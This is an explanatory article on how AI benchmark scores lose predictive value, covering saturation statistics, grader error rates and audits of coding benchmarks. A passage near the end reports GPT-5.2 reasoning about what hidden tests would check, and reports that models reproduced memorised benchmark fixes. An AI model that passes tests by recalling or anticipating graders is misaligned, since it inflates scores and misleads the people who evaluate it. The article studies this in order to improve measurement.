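# Evaluating generative AI when benchmark scores stop predicting performance

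## What a benchmark score is supposed to predict

In artificial intelligence (AI), a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare models. Generative models produce text, computer code or images on request. The best known are large language models, which contain billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set these numbers by training the model to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text. Developers usually publish benchmark scores with a new model, and customers, researchers and governments take those scores as evidence of what the model can do.

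Benchmarking took its modern form in the late 1980s. DARPA, the US military's research agency, had funded a good deal of AI work with disappointing results. It then began to set concrete problems, release public data for building solutions, and test the results on data it had withheld, as Freiesleben and Zezulka recount in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025).

Learning to predict words is only the first stage of training a language model today. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a smaller set of examples, such as good answers to customers' questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task repeatedly, a program or a person scores the attempts, and the training strengthens whatever behaviour scored high. Either method can raise a benchmark score without improving the model as much on other tasks, if the training tasks resemble the test closely enough.

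### How a score is made

GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics word problems, is a simple example. A problem might read: "A baker fills six trays with twelve rolls each and sells fifty. How many rolls remain?" The evaluator puts the question into a prompt, the text that the model receives, perhaps with an instruction to end with only a number. A grader, meaning whatever decides whether an answer is right, compares the final number in the model's reply with the stored answer (22) and records 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides such a benchmark into a phenomenon (here multi-step mathematical reasoning), a task (answering the word problems) and a metric (exact match). Anyone can inspect the task and the metric in the benchmark's files, but the claim that they capture the phenomenon needs a supporting argument.

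A coding item has more parts. Suppose the task is to repair a calendar program that crashes on 29 February. The prompt contains a user's report of the crash. A scaffold, the software around the model, lets the model open files, edit them, run commands and read the results repeatedly until it stops or the budget runs out. The grader is a set of software tests. Some fail on the faulty version and should pass after the repair, and others check that the repair has broken nothing else. The item counts as solved if every test passes. A failure may come from the model, the scaffold, the budget or a badly written test, but the score is 0 in each case.

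The overall benchmark score is usually the average over items, so 130 items solved out of 200 gives 65%. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in February 2026, distinguishes two things this score can be used to measure: benchmark accuracy (the share of these particular questions the model gets right) and generalized accuracy (the share it would get right across the larger population of similar questions). Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy while their generalized accuracies remain too uncertain to tell apart, because estimates of generalized accuracy also depend on which questions happened to be chosen.

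Freiesleben and Zezulka set three conditions for reading the average score as generalized accuracy: the model must be independent of the test items, the items must be a random sample from one population, and there must be enough of them. If a model scores 65% on 200 items, the margin of sampling error is six or seven points either way. With 10,000 items, it is about one point. Evaluators often omit this margin. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

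### What the score stands for

Kearns (2025) writes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that users want to know whether a system can do mathematics because that determines whether it can file their taxes or price their insurance. They have little interest in its result on any one mathematics benchmark.

A benchmark score is supposed to predict capability and performance in use. A capability is what a model can do under stated conditions, such as a given set of tools, budget and instructions, rather than what one test run recorded. Performance in use is how well a model, or a person working with it, does on real tasks outside any test.

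Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Predictive validity is the degree to which a score forecasts results on other tasks or in use. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) applies the term to forecasts of a system's performance after deployment. A medical exam may measure a model's medical knowledge very well and still poorly predict how patients fare when they ask the model for advice. A test can also predict other results without measuring the ability it names, and I think this happens more often than benchmark labels suggest. Kearns found that model size dominates language-model results so heavily that estimates of separate abilities tend to become proxies for size. A mislabelled test that tracks size could therefore still forecast many other results.

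Concern about construct validity predates today's language models. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022) compared tests of "general" ability to a museum in a Sesame Street storybook that supposedly holds everything in the world. They argue that any collection of tasks is finite and specific, so it cannot stand for something as open as "language understanding". In the later review by Bean and colleagues, only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to.

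### Four ways a score can fail

People call a benchmark broken for at least four reasons, and each has its own remedy.

A benchmark may be saturated, meaning that the best models all score near the maximum and the benchmark can no longer separate them. On MNIST, an old test of reading handwritten digits, current methods reach about 99.87%. That score can be accurate and still not help anyone choose between two good models. Harder test items solve this problem.

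A benchmark score can overstate a model's ability. The test questions may have been in its training data, training on the format may have let it answer without much of the ability being tested, or it may have exploited a flaw in the grader. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) also see a structural cause: a task precise enough to grade automatically is also precise enough for a developer to optimise against.

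A benchmark score can also understate what a model can do. An agent (a model that works through many steps with tools) may fail a job it is able to do because it meets a CAPTCHA, hits a limit on requests or gets stuck on a fragile menu. A clumsy prompt or a small budget can also make it fail. Kapoor and colleagues stress that one benchmark can overstate and understate capability at once, since optimisation raises scores while these obstacles lower them. An average score may therefore look plausible even when both errors are large.

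Finally, a score can be accurate and measure the wrong thing. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how each benchmark ranked them. Two tests of social bias should agree more with each other than with a test of reasoning. But BBQ-accuracy, a widely used bias score, ranked the models more like the reasoning benchmarks did than like the other bias benchmarks did. It is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases, so a developer could report progress on bias when the model had mostly become better at reasoning. Benchmarks with the same capability label, such as "reasoning" or "knowledge", also often agreed no more closely with each other than with benchmarks under a different label. Weak agreement does not by itself prove that a test is flawed, because two benchmarks may define "reasoning" differently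 and both be sound, but it does show which benchmarks' items someone should examine.

Testing a model on new questions of the same kind helps distinguish an inflated score from a test that measures the wrong ability. If the model scores lower on the new questions and they are no harder, the old score was probably too high. If the score holds, the test may still measure the wrong ability, which can only be found by comparing the results with other tests or with real work.

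### Why the order can survive when the level does not

The proviso about difficulty mattered a great deal in image classification. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs, and its best-known benchmark requires a model to assign each picture to one of 1,000 classes. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet beat its rivals on this benchmark by about ten percentage points and set off the rise of deep learning. Researchers then tuned models against the same public test images for years, so they had reason to fear that the scores were inflated.

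In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set to check whether models' accuracy on the original carried over to new images. They collected photographs from the same source, Flickr, and from a similar period, and gave paid online workers nearly the same instructions as the original team had used. When they ran old and new models on 10,000 of the new images, accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower than on the original test. The best model on the original images fell from 83% to 72%, and AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44%. The models' ranking barely changed, with the original top model coming third and AlexNet placing 64th on both tests.

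A straight line fitted the results well, with new accuracy equal to about 1.11 times the original accuracy, minus 20.2 points. If years of tuning had fitted the later models to quirks of the old images, their gains should have shrunk on new ones, and the slope would have been below 1. Instead, each point gained on the old test came with slightly more than a point on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were a little harder for the models, though they could not exclude a form of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by about the same amount.

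Small choices in selecting images had large effects. For each photograph, the team recorded the share of workers who had picked it as a member of its class. When they matched these shares to the original test, average accuracy fell by 11.8 points; when they took the photographs that most workers picked, it rose by 2.1. The images were correctly labelled in both cases. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) later found, in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, that the matching had introduced a statistical bias. After they measured the shares again and corrected for the bias, only about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. The correction doesn't affect the finding about the models' order, but it shows that much of the drop came from how the replication chose its pictures, so the drop is weak evidence that the original scores were inflated.

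A simple model from Recht and colleagues shows how order can outlast level. Give each classifier a skill s and each image a difficulty, and let the chance of a correct answer depend on skill minus difficulty. If difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the expected accuracy is

Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Take two classifiers with skills 1.5 and 1.0, and set σ to 1. On a test with mean difficulty 0 they score about 86% and 76%. Raise the mean difficulty to 0.5 and they score about 76% and 64%. The better classifier now has the score that the weaker one had before, so the level depends on the test as much as on the classifier. The order cannot change, because the formula always rises with s. Recht and colleagues offer this as an illustration and do not claim that it is the true explanation.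 Its key assumption is that one number describes each classifier's skill on both tests.

Freiesleben and Zezulka review similar evidence from the period and conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which classifier is better at image classification, but not about the error rate to expect on other pictures. Even the ranking is less reliable when scores are close. When experts allowed several correct labels for each image, the gaps between models narrowed.

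### Why flawed benchmarks still drove progress

Benchmarks both measure and govern machine learning research, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), an interview with the computer scientist Moritz Hardt. Hardt calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". According to statistical theory, researchers should have kept test data locked away. They instead put it on the internet and tuned against it for years, but still made real advances.

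*The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, argues that rankings carry over from one dataset to another but absolute scores do not. An engineer choosing between two designs needs only the ranking. The most striking support comes from ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that its makers designed to differ from ImageNet in almost everything except size. Researchers took the main designs from the ImageNet years and trained them from scratch on ImageNot, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

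Hardt does not extend this reassurance to language models. The models competing on ImageNet had trained on the same data. Language models train on vast and mostly undisclosed collections, so one model's training may simply have prepared it better for the test than another's. A single number, as in the skill model above, is then no longer enough to describe each competitor.

Combining many tasks into one ranking creates another problem, because the order of two models can depend on which other models are included. Suppose that model A beats model B on two tasks, B beats A on a third, and models are ranked by their average place, so A leads. If two weaker models are added that come last on the first two tasks but land between B and A on the third, A drops to fourth on that task and B takes the overall lead, though A's and B's answers haven't changed. Hardt reports that adding weak models to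 popular multi-task benchmarks can reorder the leaders.

### Which claim the score has to support

A benchmark score can be good for one purpose and bad for another, so evaluators have to establish the purpose first. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) holds that the particular claim needs validation, and that stronger claims need more evidence. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, likewise tells evaluators to decide why they are testing before they choose a benchmark. Even NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft guide to the method, acknowledges that such tests cannot meet every objective.

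An evaluator who only wants to know which of two models is better doesn't need their absolute scores to be accurate. The items must be hard enough to separate the models, the grader must treat both alike, and neither model may have had special preparation. It is less obvious whether both should receive the same prompt. NAAIMES calls for identical scoring in every case but allows the prompts to differ when the aim is to see what each model is capable of, since a prompt that suits one model may make another perform worse.

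An evaluator who wants to know what level of work a model can do needs the score itself to be accurate. The tasks have to represent the work, and a human result on the same tasks gives the percentage a reference point. But Bean and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

An average over hundreds of low-budget attempts is a poor measure of the best a model can do. For that, Kapoor and colleagues favour a few long attempts with generous budgets, in which people may remove obstacles unrelated to the ability being studied. A success shows that the task is within the model's reach, but not how often the model would complete it. The method also cannot rank models reliably, because chance differences between runs can exceed the differences between models.

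The hardest claim to draw from a benchmark score is that a model helps people. For example, GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, beat a leading operational forecasting system on several WeatherBench measures. But Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that the usual measures penalise missed storms too lightly, and that models like GraphCast tend to produce blurred forecasts at longer range, which hedge against error. An energy company planning its backup supply might do worse with the higher-scoring forecast. The direct way to test whether a language model helps people is what NAAIMES calls a human uplift study, which compares people who have the system with people who have only what they would otherwise use, such as an internet search.

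## Checking whether the benchmark can still tell models apart

Saturation is the easiest benchmark failure to check for, because all you need is a leaderboard and the number of items in the test. It is also becoming common. Stanford HAI's yearly survey, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), notes that tests meant to stay hard for years now saturate within months. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), which benchmarks new models independently of their developers, dropped GPQA Diamond from its main index because the best models had saturated it. The test has 198 graduate-level science questions, on which experts with PhDs score about 65%.

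### Comparing first place with fifth

The standard error of a score is the typical size of the error that comes from the choice of items. For a score s, written as a fraction, on n items that are each right or wrong, it is

√(s(1 − s) / n).

The margin of six or seven points on a score of 65% from 200 items is 1.96 times this number.

To check a benchmark, take the scores of the five best models and compute the standard error of the gap between the first (s₁) and the fifth (s₅):

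√(s₁(1 − s₁)/n + s₅(1 − s₅)/n).

Then ask whether the gap exceeds it. If it doesn't, the order of the top five is mostly noise.

An invented benchmark has 500 items, a top score of 80.9% and a fifth-highest score of 77.5%. The gap is 3.4 points and its standard error is 2.6 points, so the benchmark narrowly passes. The usual statistical test for a difference between two models requires a gap of 1.96 standard errors, which is 5.0 points here. The benchmark would need about 1,100 items for a 3.4-point gap to meet that standard.

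Even 1.96 is lenient here, because a leaderboard sorts its entries, and five equally good models would still finish in some order. If their errors were independent, the gap between the highest and lowest scores would average about 1.6 standard errors and exceed 2.7 about one time in twenty. An evaluator claiming that the top five really differ should therefore look for a ratio of nearly three.

The formula also treats the two scores as if they came from separate tests, but both models answered the same questions, and a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. An evaluator with item-by-item results can account for this by counting the items that only one of the two models solves. Suppose the top model solves 25 items that the fifth misses, and the fifth solves 8 that the top model misses. The gap is still 17 items, or 3.4 points, but its standard error falls to 1.1 points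 and the ratio rises to three. If a leaderboard gives only averages, the evaluator has to use the cruder formula.

An evaluator comparing models should also keep one leaderboard entry per model and hold the scaffold fixed where possible. Terminal-Bench, for example, is a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. On one version of the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, GPT-5.5 came both first with 83.4% and fifth with 78.2%. The two entries used different scaffolds, so the five-point gap reflects a difference between scaffolds.

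### The saturation index

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turned this comparison into a scale from 0 to 1. If R is the gap between first and fifth divided by its standard error, the saturation index is

exp(−R²).

The index is 1 when the top five scores are identical, and about 0.02 when the gap is twice its standard error. Akhtar and colleagues call an index of 0.7 or more high, 0.9 or more very high, below 0.3 low, and below 0.01 very low.

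Their standard error differs from the textbook one only in that, by default, they replace the number of test items with its square root, so 500 items count as about 22. In the invented example, this raises the standard error from 2.6 points to 12.1, lowers R from 1.33 to 0.28, and gives an index of about 0.92, which is very high saturation. With all 500 items counted, the index is about 0.17, which is low saturation.

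Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the item count because their benchmarks ranged from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand. With full counts, the largest benchmarks would have had tiny standard errors and looked unsaturated even if their top models were nearly level. Discounting the item count a little also makes sense because questions about the same passage are not independent and a model's score varies between repeated runs. But those reasons don't justify a square root, and the discounted figure no longer estimates sampling error. Although the default index is reasonable for comparing benchmarks, the full count is the better starting point for deciding whether one model has beaten another.

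When Akhtar and colleagues switched from the square root to the full count, the ranking of their benchmarks by saturation barely changed (the rank correlation was 0.92, where 1 means an identical order), but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. Using the top three models instead of the top five also gave a correlation of 0.92, and 48.3% stayed in the same category. Five benchmarks for which they publish the details show how categories can change while the order barely does. The last column applies their formula with the full count.

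| Benchmark | Items | Gap, first to fifth (points) | Index, square root of size | Index, full size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | under 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | under 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | under 0.001 |

The five benchmarks are in the same order in both columns, but all of them change category. Comparisons such as "more saturated than most" are therefore fairly safe, while the number of benchmarks classed as saturated depends on the setting. Counting every item can only lower the index, so that number is at least as high under the default.

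### What 60 benchmarks had in common

Akhtar and colleagues computed the index for 60 text benchmarks. They started mainly from the benchmarks in 61 reports that large developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, kept those that appeared in at least five reports, and added others to cover more languages and formats. A team of 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's age, size, format, origin and known faults. At the default setting, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had a high or very high index, including 14 with a very high one.

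Of the benchmarks over five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those under two. This trend was not statistically significant on its own, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of evaluation failures, calls it suggestive but not proof of a general law that benchmarks saturate with age. In a regression that included all the recorded properties, age and test-set size were the most consistently associated with saturation. Akhtar and colleagues think that developers' repeated tuning against a fixed target draws the top scores together, though they say their data cannot establish the cause. Older tests were also written for weaker models, which would produce the same pattern.

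Larger test sets had lower saturation, partly because the formula includes the number of items. At the default setting, a test with sixteen times as many items gets twice the R from the same scores. More items do help an evaluator tell close models apart, but the association is weaker evidence that large tests stay difficult for longer.

The study found no difference in saturation between public benchmarks and those with private test sets, and concludes that secrecy alone does not prevent saturation. However, only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If hiding the questions halved the rate of saturation from 50% to 25%, two or more of four private benchmarks would still be saturated about a quarter of the time, and the benefit would not show. The result also has no bearing on the main reason for hiding questions, which is to keep them out of training data, because a model can reach the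 ceiling of a private test without having trained on its questions.

Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Several, including the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI, still separated the top models after long exposure. But crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average, and Akhtar and colleagues still list age as a possible explanation, so the finding is promising but doesn't prove that expert writing prevents saturation. Age also explains most of the apparent advantage of multilingual benchmarks, which were 33 months old on average, compared with 49 months for English-only ones. Asking for free-form answers instead of multiple choice made no detectable difference to saturation.

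### Stuck, mastered or too coarse

A benchmark can stop separating the top models even when their scores are well below the highest the test allows. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and reserve saturation for cases in which the top scores are also close to that limit. On MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. On LiveBench, which its makers regularly refresh with new questions, the top five were also about a point apart, but at around 79%.

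The index alone cannot distinguish these cases, because it depends mostly on the gap and treats the best observed score as the ceiling. Some of the 29 "saturated" benchmarks may be stagnant instead, so an evaluator also has to check how high the scores are. The highest achievable score may be below 100%, because faulty tasks can reject correct answers.

Other definitions of saturation have their own weaknesses. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), a statistical study of 39 models, treats a benchmark as saturated once the best models pass 90%. On a large enough test, though, scores of 92% and 96% can still be clearly different. The study also proposes tracking the standard deviation of scores among models from the same period. This includes all the models, but a few weak ones can keep the standard deviation high even when the best models score about the same.

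When scores are both level and near the ceiling, the models may have mastered the task. If the test is valid, that is a good result, and Akhtar and colleagues stress that saturation is not a fault in itself. But the models may still differ in the ability, with the test having too few items, or items too easy, to show the difference. Testing them on new, harder items that measure the same ability helps to tell which has happened. Scores should stay high and close together if the models have mastered the task, and spread out if the old test was too coarse.

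A stricter scoring rule can sometimes separate models again without new test items. AutomationBench-AA tests agents on 657 office workflows in simulated business software. When Artificial Analysis gave partial credit in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5% and Grok 4.6 came second with 66.7%. When it counted only workflows that the agent completed in full without breaking a rule, GPT-6 Astra scored 41.6% and Claude Fable 5.1 came second with 32.1%. The lead grew from 1.8 points to 9.5. Both scoring rules are reasonable, but a company that needs the whole workflow done should care more about the stricter one.

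### Which benchmarks of late 2026 still separate the best models

Artificial Analysis publishes the leading scores on many benchmarks and the number of tasks in each, which is enough for a rough check. The table compares first place with third and counts every task. Where Artificial Analysis ran each task several times, the standard error shown is an upper limit, because repeated runs average out some of the random variation but do not add tasks.

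| Benchmark | Tasks | First and third scores | Gap (points) | Standard error of gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 96.3%, 95.3% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 91.4%, 89.9% | 1.5 | 4.4 | 0.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 67.2%, 64.1% | 3.1 | 8.3 | 0.4 |
| GDP.pdf | 100 | 33.2%, 26.2% | 7.0 | 6.4 | 1.1 |
| AutomationBench-AA, full completion | 657 | 41.6%, 28.3% | 13.3 | 2.6 | 5.1 |

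Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* and *Terminal-Bench 2.1* show that the top scores on both tests leave little room for improvement, and that one model at different settings holds the top two places on each. Terminal-Bench 4.0 is much harder, but in late November 2026 three models from different companies scored within about three points of each other, according to Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*. That makes the test stagnant by Akhtar and colleagues' definition. In September the gap between first and third had been ten points, but even that was only about 1.2 standard errors. Scores on GDP.pdf, which tests reasoning over long professional documents, are far from the ceiling, but the test barely separated September's leading models, while AutomationBench-AA separated them clearly.

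Some newer tests use Elo ratings, a system from chess, instead of percentage scores. Judges compare two models' work on the same task, and a larger lead in the ratings means a higher chance of winning. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* reports on one such test, in which agents produce spreadsheets, presentations and memos for long business projects. Counting one entry per model, the leader in early December 2026 was Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 1811 and the fifth was Gemini 4 Neon at 1697, each with a margin of error of about ten points. The test clearly separates first place from fifth, but the margins for first and second overlap. All 91 tasks come from only four projects, so the order might not hold on other projects.

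GDPval-AA, with 220 tasks from 44 occupations, is worse at telling models apart. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* lists the first model at 1866 and the fifth at 1830, with margins of 26 and 27. If these are the usual 95% margins, the gap is about 1.9 standard errors, below the 2.7 needed when comparing the first and last of a sorted top five. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* now labels the test "legacy".

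Harder tests have stopped models from scoring near the maximum, but they don't always distinguish between models, because realistic tasks are expensive to write and the tests have fewer of them. For tests scored as percentages, the standard error of the gap between two models can be as large as √(0.5/n), where n is the number of questions. This maximum is about 2 points for the 1,000 questions of HLE-Diamond, a revised selection from Humanity's Last Exam, but 11 points for the 40 research-level physics problems in the hard subset of CritPt v2. Six of the nine tests in the late-2026 version of the Artificial Analysis index have 132 tasks or fewer, and those six carry 70% of the weight.

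### When to retire, extend or keep a benchmark

Evaluators can stop using a benchmark to compare the best models when those models' scores are level and near the true ceiling, and harder items of the same kind would no longer test anything users need. They gain little by continuing to use it after that. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) describes how researchers kept competing over hundredths of a percentage point on SQuAD, a reading test, after models had matched human scores.

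A benchmark should be retired only for a particular group of models and test procedure, because it may still separate smaller models or show that an update has damaged a basic skill. *EvalSafetyGap* similarly treats saturation as specific to models of a certain date under a stated protocol. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 no longer come with scores for MATH-500 or MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, although Indian models have their strongest results on these tests. It also cautions that a missing score is not evidence of saturation, since a developer may leave out a test because of its cost or an unflattering result.

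Extending a benchmark makes sense when the ability it tests still matters but the test has become too small or too easy. Many of Terminal-Bench's tasks had become saturated, so its maintainers released Terminal-Bench 3.0 with 74 harder ones, on which the best models at first scored about 34%. They also gave releases version numbers and a procedure for carrying results over. If models score about the same but well below the maximum, adding more tasks of the same difficulty may be enough. On the invented benchmark, increasing the number of items from 500 to about 2,100 would raise the ratio for the same gap from 1.3 to 2.7.

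A benchmark with a clear gap at the top is worth keeping if it measures something useful. A stagnant one may be worth keeping too, because a new kind of model can pull ahead on it. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* points out that changing the set of tests makes progress over the years harder to follow. Artificial Analysis held back changes to its index during a run of major model releases to keep it stable. Good replacements are also hard to make. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, argues that the field has a much clearer method for raising scores than for creating meaningful benchmarks at the frontier. Running the old and new versions on the same models for a while keeps the two series of scores comparable.

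Akhtar and colleagues advise benchmark makers to decide, when they design a test, what conditions would lead them to revise or retire it. For example, a maker could commit to a review whenever the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models stays below two standard errors for two successive generations of models. Akhtar and colleagues also advise makers to publish the uncertainty and the spread of the top scores alongside the best result.

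## Auditing the tasks and the grader

A saturation check uses the recorded passes and fails without verifying them. If the best models all score around 80%, the other 20% may be tasks they cannot do or tasks on which the grader marks correct answers as wrong. Some of the 80% may also be wrong answers that passed. To find out, someone has to read the tasks and the answers.

### Two errors that pull in opposite directions

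A grader makes a false rejection when it marks correct work as wrong, and a false acceptance when it marks wrong work as correct. Let p be the share of tasks that a model truly solves, r the share of its correct answers that the grader rejects, and a the share of its wrong answers that the grader accepts. The recorded score is

p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a.

If a grader rejects a fraction r of correct solutions and accepts a fraction a of incorrect ones, a perfect model scores only 1 − r, and a model that solves nothing still scores a. The measured difference between any two models is the real difference multiplied by 1 − r − a.

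Datacurve, a company with its own coding benchmark, estimated both rates for a competing benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It drew 30 tasks at random, ran ten model configurations on each task three times, and had a language model judge whether each patch (a set of code changes) solved the problem. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, SWE-Bench Pro's tests accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. At those rates, a model that solves 80% of the tasks scores 62.5% and one that solves 60% scores 49%, so a 20-point lead shrinks to 13.5. The two errors cancel out for a model that solves about 26% of the tasks, so models weaker than that score too high and stronger ones score too low.

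In the same comparison, Datacurve's own benchmark, DeepSWE, had error rates of 0.3% and 1.1%. The company had an obvious interest in that result, and the judge it used was a model, which can also make mistakes.

The formula assumes that the grader makes errors at the same rates for every model. In practice, errors cluster in particular tasks, and a model that has already seen the original solution may pass a test that rejects other models' correct solutions. Grading errors can therefore change how models rank as well as their scores.

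### Reading the instructions against the hidden tests

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from bug reports and requests for changes in 12 open-source Python projects. Its grader runs tests, hidden from the model, that the projects' developers wrote for their own fixes, so the tests can fail a different fix that works just as well.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the company tried to remove the unfair tasks. It hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 tasks. Three of them independently rated each task from 0 to 3 for vague instructions and for tests that reject valid solutions, and OpenAI excluded any task that received even one rating of 2 or more. In one task from the original benchmark, a user complained that a library ignored one of its settings. The hidden test required a warning whose exact wording the library's developers had agreed on in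 a discussion that the model could not see.

This screening removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI selected 500 of the remainder as SWE-bench Verified. The best score for its GPT-4o model rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so an easier mix of tasks cannot explain the whole increase. The research group Epoch AI later estimated that 5–10% of the selected tasks still had errors (Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*).

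By early 2026 progress on the benchmark had slowed, with the top score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to determine whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. The company ran its o3 model 64 times and selected the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. Repeated runs help because a single failure may be bad luck. At least six experienced engineers then reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported.

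They found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks, or about 82:

- About 49 had narrow tests, which enforce details of the implementation that a correct solution doesn't need. In one, the hidden tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the instructions. A solution that worked but used another name failed at once.
- About 26 had wide tests, which check for behaviour that the instructions never requested. One came from a change that fixed three separate problems in a mathematics library. The instructions described one of them and the tests covered all three.
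- About seven had other flaws.

An auditor can find both kinds by listing everything the tests check and asking, for each item, whether the instructions state it or a competent engineer could infer it from the surrounding code. It also matters whether the tests check everything in the instructions, because a wrong answer can pass if it violates only untested requirements.

The figure of 59.4% applies only to tasks that were hard for o3. The 82 flawed tasks are at least 16.4% of the full 500, and the true share could be higher because the engineers did not review 362 of the tasks. Even 16.4% is well above Epoch AI's estimate. If no model could pass the flawed tasks, the highest achievable score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the leader's 80.9%. In that case, much of the slowdown would have occurred because scores were approaching a limit that nobody had measured.

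### Passing a test that should be nearly impossible

GPT-5.2 solved 31 flawed tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the instructions did not explicitly mention. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the software had gained this parameter in about version 4.1 and decided to add it because hidden tests would check for the new behaviour.

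OpenAI then tested whether GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview had memorized any of the benchmark. For each task, it gave GPT-5 the instructions, the tests and the reference fix. GPT-5 had 15 turns to elicit task details from the tested model and could change its approach after each reply. A judge model rated how much new information each reply contained. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer, and people reviewed the examples OpenAI published.

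For some tasks, all three models could reproduce the reference fix or exact details of the instructions. Given a short hint, GPT-5.2 reproduced the condition that a fix had added to a login function. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a programmer's comment from the changed code. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the instructions and the fix.

The probe shows that the models had seen at least some of the answers in training. It doesn't show how much this raised their scores, because OpenAI published examples but not how often they occurred, and a model that can recall a fix when questioned may not use that memory during a test. OpenAI did find evidence that models succeed more often on problems they have seen. A capable model can pass a fair test without having seen the fix, but when a narrow test requires an arbitrary function name, remembering the name may be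 almost the only way to pass. Top scores therefore depend more on exposure to the answers when a benchmark has more flawed tasks.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, on which its probe had found fewer and milder signs of memorisation.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

The recommendation lasted five months. SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public tasks, which are longer than those in SWE-bench Verified, and the best score on them rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI published a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

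This time an automated filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Those tasks then went through two separate reviews. In the first, AI agents made several independent passes over each task, inspecting it in its working environment, running the tests and studying how attempts had failed. A researcher then made the final decisions and judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five experienced engineers reviewed each task and formed their own view before consulting the automated analysis. They judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

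Besides tests that were too strict and instructions that left out requirements, the reviewers found misleading instructions and tests that checked too little. In an example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the instructions called for a single space but the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

The estimate could be off in either direction. Nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter passed, and some may be broken too. But the engineers saw only flagged tasks, which may have made them more inclined to find fault. Mixing in some unflagged tasks, without telling the reviewers which they were, would test for both problems.

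If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model can earn at most 70 points from the other 70%. A score of 80.3% must therefore include at least 10.3 points from broken tasks, or about 75 tasks. That minimum assumes the model passed every sound task. If it passed 90% of them, about 17 points came from broken tasks. The minimum falls to 7.7 points with the lower count of 200 broken tasks and rises to 14.4 with the higher count of 249.

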